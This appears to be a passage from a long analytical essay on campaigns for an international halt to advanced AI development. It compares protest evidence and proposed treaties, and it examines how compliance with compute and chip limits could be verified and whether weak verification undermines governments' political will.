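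The February figure is the most reliable of the larger ones, because a reporter and the organisers roughly agree. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands" of marchers, which is almost certainly wrong, since neither organiser claimed close to that many. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking Spectator column, Evans (2026) put attendance at the opening rally of what was evidently the same march at 100.

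The marchers in February directed their main demand at companies, not legislators. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement in AI models, in a statement that Irreplaceable now quotes to recruit protesters. He asked for less than the pause the marchers wanted, and nothing suggests that the march caused his statement.

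Irreplaceable, not PauseAI, organised the walkout of 20 October. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions launched the non-profit in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centres. If all 50 places had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200, but San Francisco may not have been typical. Walking out on a Tuesday can mean losing pay or missing classes, so by Tilly's standards each participant showed more commitment than someone who marches on a Saturday.

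The figure of 1,000 people at PauseAI's November rally comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on a small AI news site about a different march. Mills says PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date, but does not say where it took place. No established newspaper or broadcaster appears to have reported the number, so it should count as PauseAI's own claim for now. The report of several hundred people in Stockholm is somewhat better supported. It comes from Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary that cites the Swedish news service Omni.

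PauseAI's British chapter estimated in spring 2026 that attendance at its protests was doubling about every seven months. If the November figure is right and comparable, attendance more than tripled in the nine months after the February march, doubling about every five months. The chapter has imagined a march of a million people in Westminster that forces the prime minister to open talks on a pause. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, which would last until September 2032 at seven months each, or January 2031 at five. ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive sooner, before 2030. The chapter, however, expects an AI disaster to bring most of the million out at once.

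### Telling legislators what voters think

The growth of the protests doesn't show that they affect legislators. Politicians who hear from many voters may already have been sympathetic, or may represent places where opinion was changing anyway. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators hear from voters.

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a 2008 special session. They sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, so those whose districts disliked a proposal became less likely to support it.

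PauseAI can conclude from this that legislators often misjudge their voters and will correct themselves when they learn more. But the people in the survey had not organised, marched or written to anybody. If a politician will respond to a page of local poll results, polling every constituency might achieve some of what PauseAI wants from a movement, for much less money.

A halt would probably be a harder case. New Mexico's legislators were voting on state spending, a familiar subject on which they could deliver what voters wanted. Few people have settled views about superintelligence, so a small change in a poll's wording could alter the result. And a British MP who learned that her constituents favoured a treaty could not give them one, because it would also depend on the United States and China.

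Bergan and Cole tested something closer to PauseAI's method in *Call Your Legislator* (2015). Michigan's legislature, with 148 members, was considering a bill against bullying in schools. They randomly assigned some members to receive phone calls from constituents who supported the bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator would vote for it by about 12 percentage points. With so few legislators in the experiment, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

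An increase of 12 points across the House of Commons would add 78 votes, enough to decide many close divisions, but the effect is unlikely to be that large for a halt. Bullying is easy to understand, and a law against it threatens no major industry. The calls in Michigan also concerned a particular bill that was coming to a vote, whereas MPs have probably never voted on banning superintelligence. ControlAI's British supporters sent emails asking for something much easier, a signature on a statement, and seem to have won very few. This suggests that messages about AI have less influence than the Michigan calls had, though it isn't experimental evidence.

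The goal is international, but calls like these could at best change how one country votes. That would be most useful in the United States, whose government would have to join any effective halt. PauseAI leaves campaigning there to PauseAI US.

### Rain, rallies and news

Researchers cannot assign protests to towns at random, so *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as a substitute. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in more than 500 places. The paper compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been about equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain kept people at home and had nothing to do with their politics, so later differences between the counties probably resulted from the size of the rallies.

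Where the weather was good, the local movement became stronger, more people came to share its views, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend. Members of Congress with larger protests in their districts later voted more conservatively.

This is the best evidence that one day of peaceful protest can change how legislators vote, and it fits PauseAI's theory well. People met at the Tea Party rallies and kept organising afterwards, much as PauseAI hopes newcomers to its marches will. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part, or roughly 800 to 1,600 in each place. That is encouraging for PauseAI, because its November rally, if it really drew 1,000, was about as big as an ordinary Tea Party rally.

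Unlike groups seeking an AI pause, the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies on the same day. It also had friendly television coverage and complained about taxes, which voters already understood. Its supporters could vote for an existing party that wanted their votes. People who want a pause have had few such choices, although Britain's Liberal Democrats now call for a treaty. Congress could also meet the Tea Party's demands alone, whereas an international pause would need other governments to agree. Nothing in the study suggests that a rally in London would affect a government whose citizens never saw it.

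Protests can also work through the news, by changing what people discuss and how. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests increased news coverage of civil rights and the attention Congress and the public paid to it. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Wasow estimated this by comparing otherwise similar counties. This method is weaker than using rainfall, because activists choose where to protest and may choose places where opinion is already moving. Wasow did use rainfall to study violent protests in 1968, and found that they had the opposite effect on white voters.

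Civil rights protests affected the news most when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers. Those attacks showed distant readers the injustice the marchers were describing. A march past DeepMind's offices can't show anyone what extinction by AI would look like, and police have had no reason to attack such marches. The civil rights movement was also far larger, and it could win most of what it wanted from its own national government.

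But even a small protest may influence how newspapers present a subject they already cover. Da Rui and Fournes say that the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian and other papers illustrated articles about public worry over AI with photographs from the February march. The placards in the photographs asked for a pause. The three hundred marchers therefore helped to link a general worry to one demand, which is a plausible version of Wasow's mechanism. Nobody has measured whether this made readers more likely to support a pause.

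Irreplaceable cites a larger precedent. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and Irreplaceable says Washington and Moscow then stepped back from the brink. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev did sign a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, but historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. The protesters could threaten only the American government at an election, and campaigners for a halt to advanced AI have the same difficulty with China, where voters cannot remove the leadership.

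## Why these groups leave verification to others

If letters and marches persuaded a government to seek a halt, its negotiators would need a treaty text that inspectors could work from. PauseAI and ControlAI have written only parts of one. MIRI, whose technical governance team studies how countries could enforce a halt and check on each other, has written a much fuller draft.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

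Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to halt advanced AI development, possibly for decades, in which the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries then join. Most frontier development happens in those two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would be the first members of a council that runs the agreement, and each would keep gathering its own intelligence about the other.

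The central rule limits the total computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so developers could not repeat that training run, although people could still use existing models. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book carries a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would require developers who need permission to submit their training code in advance, and would let them proceed if the new agency did not reply within 30 days. MIRI presents the draft's numbers only as best guesses.

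Inspectors can't observe computations from outside a building, so they would monitor the chips instead. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be kept in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at half capacity, 16 of them need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, while 10,000 need a little over two days.

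The chips that companies already own would be easy to find in large data centres but hard to find at small sites. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier draft, points out that one H100 draws about as much power as a home. A data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town, and its owner has usually announced it publicly. Governments would have to rely on owners to report small sites and on the police to find those who didn't. Even if the Chinese government did all this honestly, the US government would have trouble confirming it. New chips look much easier to track. Scher thinks about three factories in the world make the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count everything that leaves them.

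Once the chips are in a monitored building, inspectors still have to tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Scher describes three ways to do this, all at an early stage of research:

- The chips could report on their own work, but the state under inspection would own them and might know how to tamper with them.
- Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips. Training requires the groups to keep exchanging results, while running a finished model hardly does. Better methods of training over slow connections could defeat this.
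- The owner could hand over a record of what the chips had done, and inspectors could rerun a sample elsewhere to see whether the results matched.

At first, the agreement would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips instead.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms could let developers build increasingly capable models without exceeding the limit on training. Such improvements have historically cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

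Scher calls checks on research one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors would interview researchers, listen to whistleblowers and work inside companies, much as two resident inspectors work at every American nuclear power plant. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, and Scher's wider count, which includes hardware companies, is about 100,000. That may be few enough to track, provided that people do the research. If AI systems did most of it, inspectors would need to find out whether anyone, anywhere, was using a model to do research. Some large technology companies were already saying in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. A ban on research could also violate the First Amendment in the United States, and the courts have never clearly settled that question even for nuclear secrets.

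The coalition would not supply AI chips to countries that stayed out, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chips those countries already had to wear out or become obsolete. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing because neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which governments might accept sooner. Their judgement that the design would be sufficient today sounds more confident than Scher's account of the separate parts. The two are compatible if most of the verification comes from checks on large data centres and new chips, and if any project small enough to escape those checks is too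 small to be dangerous.

### Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes use the strategist Bill Moyer's four activist roles to explain why PauseAI leaves verification to others. Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in all four roles at the same time, and that it tends to stall when one role is empty or crowds out the rest. Citizens make it normal to be concerned about a problem, and da Rui and Fournes include science communicators and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton in this group. Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance, which da Rui and Fournes leave to groups that draw on general hostility to AI. Change Agents, such as PauseAI, organise citizens. Reformers brief politicians and draft policy. Da Rui and Fournes count MIRI and ControlAI as Reformers, but say of PauseAI, "We don't typically write policy."

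They call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic rather than a law, which seems right. It is a reasonable argument for specialising, but a movement could fill all four roles with capable people and still have nobody working on verification. Moyer was describing movements that wanted something from their own governments, where a Reformer mostly needs to know how laws get made. The scheme doesn't distinguish a Reformer who redrafts a clause for an MP from one who works out how to find a hidden data centre.

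### What PauseAI has written

PauseAI has written more about enforcement than this division of labour suggests. Its *Building the Pause Button* is an unfinished web page by volunteers who took part in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in 2025. It goes through the chip supply chain company by company, from the Dutch maker of the machines that print the circuits to the Korean and American makers of the memory. It then lists ten ways, taken from a research paper, to detect a large training run, with the weaknesses of each. For example, satellites can spot a data centre by its heat but may miss one underground. Customs records show chip imports but reveal less about a country that makes its own chips.

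The page ends by advising governments to require chip designers to install firmware, the basic software built into a chip, that stops the chip from working beyond a certain point unless the owner has a licence. It also advises them to find out where existing chips are, contact the owners and eventually get them to install the new firmware. PauseAI repeats an estimate that this kind of firmware could be in use within a year. Scher and colleagues are less confident in such methods because an owner could decline the update, and they want inspectors to locate the chips first. The volunteers' page also has flaws, such as an entry on GPS tracking that repeats the description of licensing firmware word for word.

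PauseAI's treaty proposal is shorter and covers more ground. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) calls for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs and model releases. The proposal would forbid training with more than 10^25 operations unless the developer could guarantee safety. That is ten times MIRI's limit, though the proposal would also cover any model likely to outperform GPT-4, whatever its size. The February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score on a standard exam, and added that the US and China must both take part and that no single country should have a veto. Both versions cover verification in one sentence, which lists nine methods, from tracking chips to encouraging whistleblowers. Neither specifies which methods to use first or what to do if one fails.

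### The inspectors in ControlAI's bill

ControlAI has written about limits on computation since its first months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites two policy papers that Andrea Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil in 2023, including one on a global cap on computation for advanced AI. In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that combines national rules with new international institutions to keep any country from breaking out of a ban. Its most detailed text on inspection is now the bill it drafted for Alex Sobel, which ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes as a first step toward an international agreement.

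Under ControlAI's draft, the government would first learn who was using the country's AI chips. It would designate the main suppliers of computing power, and each of these would keep a register of its customers, how much each one used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law. Ministers would also set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers, with immunity for those who acted in good faith.

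A minister could then order a "challenge inspection" of any company with duties under these rules, or of anyone the minister reasonably suspected of an offence. The inspector could enter any premises except a private home, at a reasonable time, and the bill does not mention a court warrant. The inspector could examine equipment, copy data and demand explanations. The company would also have to let the inspector test its AI systems, and the inspector could forbid the company to watch the test or keep the results. This is a sensible precaution, since a company that knew the questions could train its next model to pass. Anyone who obstructed an inspector could go to prison for up to two years.

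Ministers could order a company to stop an activity that seemed likely to break the law and to contribute to a superintelligence. In an emergency, they could order a stop for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

The bill leaves ministers to set the limits on computation and on how many chips anyone may own without supervision. Ministers would also decide what precautions developers must take to keep their systems from getting better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The draft attaches the fine for ignoring those precautions to a paragraph about the minister's duty to review them, a numbering error that Parliament's lawyers would presumably correct.

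It is less clear how an inspector would find out what the chips were doing. The bill gives inspectors the right to look at the machines but does not specify what they should look for. The register would contain whatever customers had told their supplier, and a company that trained models in its own data centre would have no customer to register. Ministers could make it report its total capacity, but inspectors would then have to tell training from ordinary use, which is the problem Scher describes.

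The bill also does little to reassure other countries. The inspectors would answer to British ministers, and nothing in the bill would admit inspectors from China or the United States. Ministers could choose to share information from an annual report with foreign governments. The government would also have to seek a treaty, which should include verification that gives "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance", but negotiators would settle the methods. This gap is understandable, because a national law can't decide what other countries will accept. Still, the bill's powers would mainly help Britain police its own companies, and few of the most advanced models come from there.

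### Skills

These groups may leave verification to others because their organisers are not engineers. This is an inference, since neither group says so outright, but PauseAI's volunteers come close. An Australian maths teacher who commented on da Rui and Fournes's appeal mentioned having no technical skills and no money, and thought meeting politicians was the most useful thing left to do. A software developer who quit a job to volunteer full time wrote, "I could not work in AI safety. But through PauseAI I can actually help." In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI says every volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist, but designing tamper-proof chips takes specialist skills.

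This is a good reason for most volunteers, who could not spend their evenings on verification research instead, but a weaker one for the organisations. Fournes and ControlAI's Samuel Buteau both had technical careers in AI before they took up advocacy, and a group that hopes to spend $50 million a year could hire engineers. An inspection regime also needs people who have negotiated treaties, run inspections or worked in intelligence. MIRI says in its draft treaty that its writers are not policymakers and don't know international law well. Some former officials who could lobby for ControlAI might be just as useful to MIRI.

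### One simple demand

Da Rui and Fournes believe that a movement needs one clear demand, which also gives them a reason to leave verification out of that demand. A demand for a pause fits on a placard more easily than a limit of 16 chips. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, ten statements that every chapter must adopt, are "stripped of technical detail by design". They are so general that they don't mention verification, a treaty or even a pause. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, also keeps the demand general. In *Pause World*, she asks for a treaty and a pause and says both could take many forms.

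This explains why PauseAI keeps verification off its placards, but a group can publish research on a subject without making it a protest slogan. *Building the Pause Button* did not prevent protests. Legislators also want more than a slogan. Another Australian volunteer told a technical researcher that PauseAI's meetings with politicians could not work without research like theirs to cite.

A simple demand also leaves the movement dependent on someone else's judgement. Suppose a government offered to register large data centres and called this a pause. To decide whether to keep protesting, supporters would need to know whether the register could detect a secret training run. Da Rui partly recognises this. In reply to a reader who worried that companies might hijack the movement, the organisation said that one of its defences was a clear demand, backed by careful drafting from groups like ControlAI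 and MIRI. PauseAI therefore has a stake in the quality of those drafts, even if it never writes one.

### Methods that are good enough to begin

Campaigners can also argue that verification needs less of their attention because it is already nearly adequate. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that governments can track AI chips as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, adds that ASML's most advanced machines sell for about $400 million each, so they are much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip. The essay concedes that someone would also have to monitor the chips already in use.

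The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons as a guide to enforcement. A warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread around the world. The argument is persuasive for algorithms and talent but less so for computing power, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town is also a visible facility, and few factories can make its chips.

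*Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying a halt and concludes that enforcement depends on detecting hidden chips. It estimates that inspectors could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent if its owner made no effort to conceal it. A pause would then be enforceable for as long as a dangerous training run needed more chips than that. Active concealment could raise the number of chips a site could hold without being found.

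MIRI wants to control groups of chips about 600 times smaller. A hidden site with just under 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit within three days, and in a year it could perform about 150 times as many operations as the limit allows. So the methods Koopmanschap and Barten studied seem good enough to stop companies from openly racing with the largest data centres, but not to enforce the limit MIRI thinks is safe.

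The margin would also shrink with time. If better algorithms kept cutting the necessary computation to a third each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years. To prevent this, governments would have to enforce the restrictions on research, which Scher considers among the hardest parts to verify. Existing methods may well be good enough for the first years of a halt, and this reason for leaving verification to others depends only on that. But someone would have to develop better methods during those years.

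### Waiting until states want a treaty

The remaining reason is that campaigners might as well concentrate first on making governments want a treaty. Once governments want one, they will pay for verification, and they already have satellites, spies, police and the power to open a data centre to foreigners. Neither group makes quite this argument, so it too is a reconstruction, but some of MIRI's work supports it. Scher's list of what the treaty lacks begins with political will, and MIRI's draft notes that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons left each country to agree the details of inspection with the inspecting agency. Some of the work also can't start early, because no campaign group can inspect a Chinese data centre or order an intelligence service to look for hidden chips.

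But other parts of the work take years and can't wait for a summit. Under MIRI's draft, countries would have 120 days to gather their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. That is enough time to move hardware but hardly enough to invent a secure chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, proposes that governments build the capability for a halt in advance. Delay also makes the task harder, because companies keep buying chips and spreading them around the world. Scher adds that a government expecting inspectors in a year might use the time to set up a secret data centre.

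Small opportunities to prepare come up before any treaty. In the summer of 2026 Germany was creating an AI security institute, and Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI's German chapter thought campaigners could help make it more useful for a pause than its British counterpart. Influencing a new institute takes contacts and persistence, which advocacy groups already have. But they would need to know what to ask for, such as staff who can inspect a data centre as well as test a model.

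Da Rui and Fournes also oppose delaying work on verification. They say some company leaders and policymakers stay in the race only because they think it is inevitable. They want campaigners to change these people's minds by showing that cooperation offers a way out, and they list "the technical architecture of the pause" among the things that would make cooperation a way out.

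## Whether weak verification holds political will back

A president who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone and wants a halt might still refuse to sign a treaty if her advisers tell her that a rival could run a secret project that nobody would find in time. Another briefing on extinction would not change her mind, because her doubts are about inspections. A campaigner counting supporters would nevertheless conclude that she lacks political will.

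The main objection to putting persuasion first is that poor verification may be one cause of weak political will, because leaders may not want a treaty they think rivals can evade.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four colleagues, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same. Baker and colleagues saw signs of this in domestic politics too. In the US Congress, technology lobbyists appeared to have stopped an effort to regulate AI by warning that tough safety rules would make America lose its lead over China. The Chinese government had also backed away from stricter proposals. If Baker and colleagues are right, fear of an unchecked rival weakens support for even modest national rules.

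Researchers at MIRI largely agree. Scher considers verifiability very important for treaties "to actually go through", and Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could help bring about agreements. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, an October 2026 blog post by josefely, explains the objection to a wider audience of readers who want a slowdown for reasons such as lost jobs. It cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, then explains why one country can't safely slow down alone.

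### Replies to the objection

One reply is that political will can come before verification, because frightened governments accept inspections they would otherwise reject. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), members of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons believed so strongly in the danger that they let an international agency into their nuclear facilities, an unprecedented degree of outside control.

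The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less helpful example for campaigners than it looks. By 1968 the International Atomic Energy Agency was eleven years old and already had inspectors, so governments knew roughly what they were accepting. The treaty also required only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. This exempted the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas in a halt to AI the two leading powers would most need inspecting.

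Another reply is that persuading governments of the danger would reduce how much verification a treaty needed. Scher points out that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, would kill its builder along with everyone else. A government that believed this would gain nothing by cheating. But the reply holds only if both sides believe it and each knows that the other does. A president who is convinced of the danger but doubts that Beijing is convinced has more reason to insist on inspectors, because a secret project could kill her citizens as well as outcompete her companies. A cheater might also plan to stop just short of superintelligence and keep the military advantage.

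Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal. On this view, the obstacle is China's objection to second place rather than a lack of awareness or verification. Better inspections would not remove that objection, and might make the deal less attractive to China by making second place harder to escape.

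Inspections can also reduce political will. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's secrets and so threaten its security. An inspector who can tell what a chip has been computing might learn about a military system. This is a reason to develop methods that reveal less, as Baker and colleagues want. It also means that better detection won't always increase political will.

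### Adding the dependence to the model

The earlier illustration used made-up figures of a 5% chance of sufficient political will and a 40% chance of adequate verification, which gave a 2% chance of a halt. Raising the chance of sufficient will by one percentage point added 0.4 points to the chance of a halt, eight times as much as raising the chance of adequate verification by one point. This calculation assumed that verification has no effect on will.

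Suppose instead that will rises in proportion to verification. Since 0.05 is one eighth of 0.4, will is then one eighth of verification at any level, unless campaigners raise it separately. Raising verification from 0.40 to 0.41 also raises will from 0.05 to 0.05125:

0.05125 × 0.41 = 0.0210, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points.

A point of will still adds 0.4 points, but that is now four times what a point of verification adds, down from eight times. Persuasion is still the better use of money unless a point of will costs more than four times as much as a point of verification.

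Will would have to depend very strongly on verification to remove the advantage of spending on will. If a 1% improvement in verification raised will by *a*%, the ratio would be 8 ÷ (1 + *a*), which reaches one to one only when *a* is 7. But the comparison is sensitive to how progress is measured. If a million dollars could raise either factor by a tenth of its current value, spending on either would be equally effective in the original model. With proportional dependence, spending on verification raises both factors by a tenth, which brings the chance of a halt to 2.42%, while spending on will brings it only to 2.2%.

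States might instead refuse any halt until verification reaches some minimum. The 40% is then easier to read as the chance that inspectors would catch a secret project in time. If governments insist on at least 50%, the chance of a halt is zero, even if campaigners raise political will from 5% to 50%.

| How will depends on verification | Gain from one more point of will | Gain from one more point of verification |
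| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0.4 points | 0.05 points |
| In proportion | 0.4 points | About 0.1 points |
| Governments refuse below 50% | None | None until verification reaches 50%, when the chance of a halt jumps to 2.5% |

Persuasion may still help even in the last case. If campaigners raised underlying support to 10% and it lasted until verification reached 50%, the chance of a halt would then jump to 5% instead of 2.5%. Persuaded governments could also pay for the research needed to bring verification up to the minimum.

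*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives a minimum of this kind from a formal model instead of assuming one. In the model, two countries pause, and each decides how much to spend on monitoring the other. The agreement can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than cooperation is worth to it. The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long a country has to respond after discovering cheating.

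The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during a pause. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep installing chips, so a follower that started cheating two years into the pause would need less than six months. Monitoring therefore becomes more expensive as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start, even though both countries are just as afraid of AI as before.

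Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The model also leaves campaigners a role, because both countries racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is cheap, and governments still have to choose cooperation. Each country gains partly from a lower risk of catastrophe, so a government that became more worried should be willing to pay for more monitoring. Persuasion can therefore lower the minimum a government insists on, though probably not to zero.

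### Four treaties

Governments limited the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to what they could verify. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Nikita Khrushchev offered no more than three. So the three governments banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Once they had narrowed the scope, they finished the text in under two weeks.

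Campaigners can cite this case as evidence that leaders who had been through the Cuban Missile Crisis did not wait for better instruments. Their critics can reply that the lack of verification prevented a full ban, and that the two superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had carried out before the treaty. But the gap between three inspections and seven suggests that political will was also lacking. American military leaders wanted to keep testing, and the Senate might well have rejected a complete ban. A similar compromise on AI would cover the largest data centres but not small sites or research on algorithms, so it would fall well short of the halt MIRI wants.

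The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, but governments signed it anyway. That counts against the idea that states always refuse to sign a treaty when verification falls below some minimum. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

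The United States could accept the risk of being deceived when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it would not lose the Cold War if the other side cheated. A government that expected a secret AI project to give its rival permanent superiority could not accept that risk as easily. Later attempts to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the US rejected a draft partly because inspectors might learn commercial and defence secrets, much as Coe and Vaynman would predict.

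Governments built a verification system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, but the treaty stalled. Its monitoring network has more than 300 working stations and laboratories and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Of the four cases, this one best supports PauseAI and ControlAI, because excellent monitoring did not produce the political will to ratify. It supports them only partly, because most of the network did not yet exist when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and opponents argued that small tests could escape detection. The network has grown since then, but the Senate has not voted again.

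PauseAI prefers the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs. Twenty-four countries signed at first, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. PauseAI hopes an AI treaty will grow the same way. Countries report their own production, and the protocol has no inspectors of its own. It restricts trade with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. Barrett, an economist whom Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when, as here, their terms make joining and complying worthwhile.

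Cheating on the CFC ban went undetected for years but did limited harm. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for about five years, and they later traced at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer could still recover. In Gan's example, a cheater needs at most a year to overtake the leader, so discovery after five years would be too late. The economic stakes were also much smaller for CFCs than for AI. Scher puts the CFC market at around $10 billion and compares it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing sales with a company's value exaggerates the gap, but Scher still estimates that the AI industry is roughly 30 times larger.

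In these cases, governments accepted weak checks when an undetected violation would do them little harm, and wanted strong checks when a violation could change the balance of power. PauseAI's other precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, fits this pattern, since it has no inspections and few armies badly wanted the weapon. A halt to advanced AI is like a ban on underground nuclear tests in that an undetected violation could change the balance of power, so governments would want strong checks.

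### Which governments would insist on verification

The United States would probably refuse an agreement if verification fell below some minimum. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* estimates that the country is about seven months ahead of China, a lead it could lose, and a formal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. The minimum would probably rise if China caught up. In Gan's model, a follower with as many chips as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

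China would presumably want proof that American companies had stopped, but it may refuse even a treaty that both sides could verify perfectly. If Goldstein and Salib are right, China would need a better offer as well as better inspections. It would also have to let foreigners near its data centres, and the secrecy problem may matter more to Beijing than to Washington.

Britain, Canada and Germany, by contrast, build few of the most advanced models, so they would lose little military advantage if another country cheated on a treaty. Verification probably has only a slight effect on their political will, and the original eight-to-one advantage may be about right for them. The British ministers who turned down Alex Sobel's bill wanted Britain to develop advanced AI, and inspections could not remove that economic objection. ControlAI has therefore had most of its success where verification matters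 least, and it would be risky to assume that the same method will work in Washington.

Even the two leading powers might behave more as the proportional model assumes if the slowdown were modest. A country that slows by a few weeks has less to fear from the other cheating than one that stops for decades, so it could do a little more as verification improved.

### What AI company staff asked for in July

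In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

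The signatories thought tools were missing, and they know better than most people what companies could measure. This is good evidence for the objection, since they show some willingness to act but say they can't do it alone. According to Fortune (2026), some experts suggested a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. But a request for tools is also easy for an employee to sign, and it doesn't commit the signatories or their employers to stop once the tools exist.

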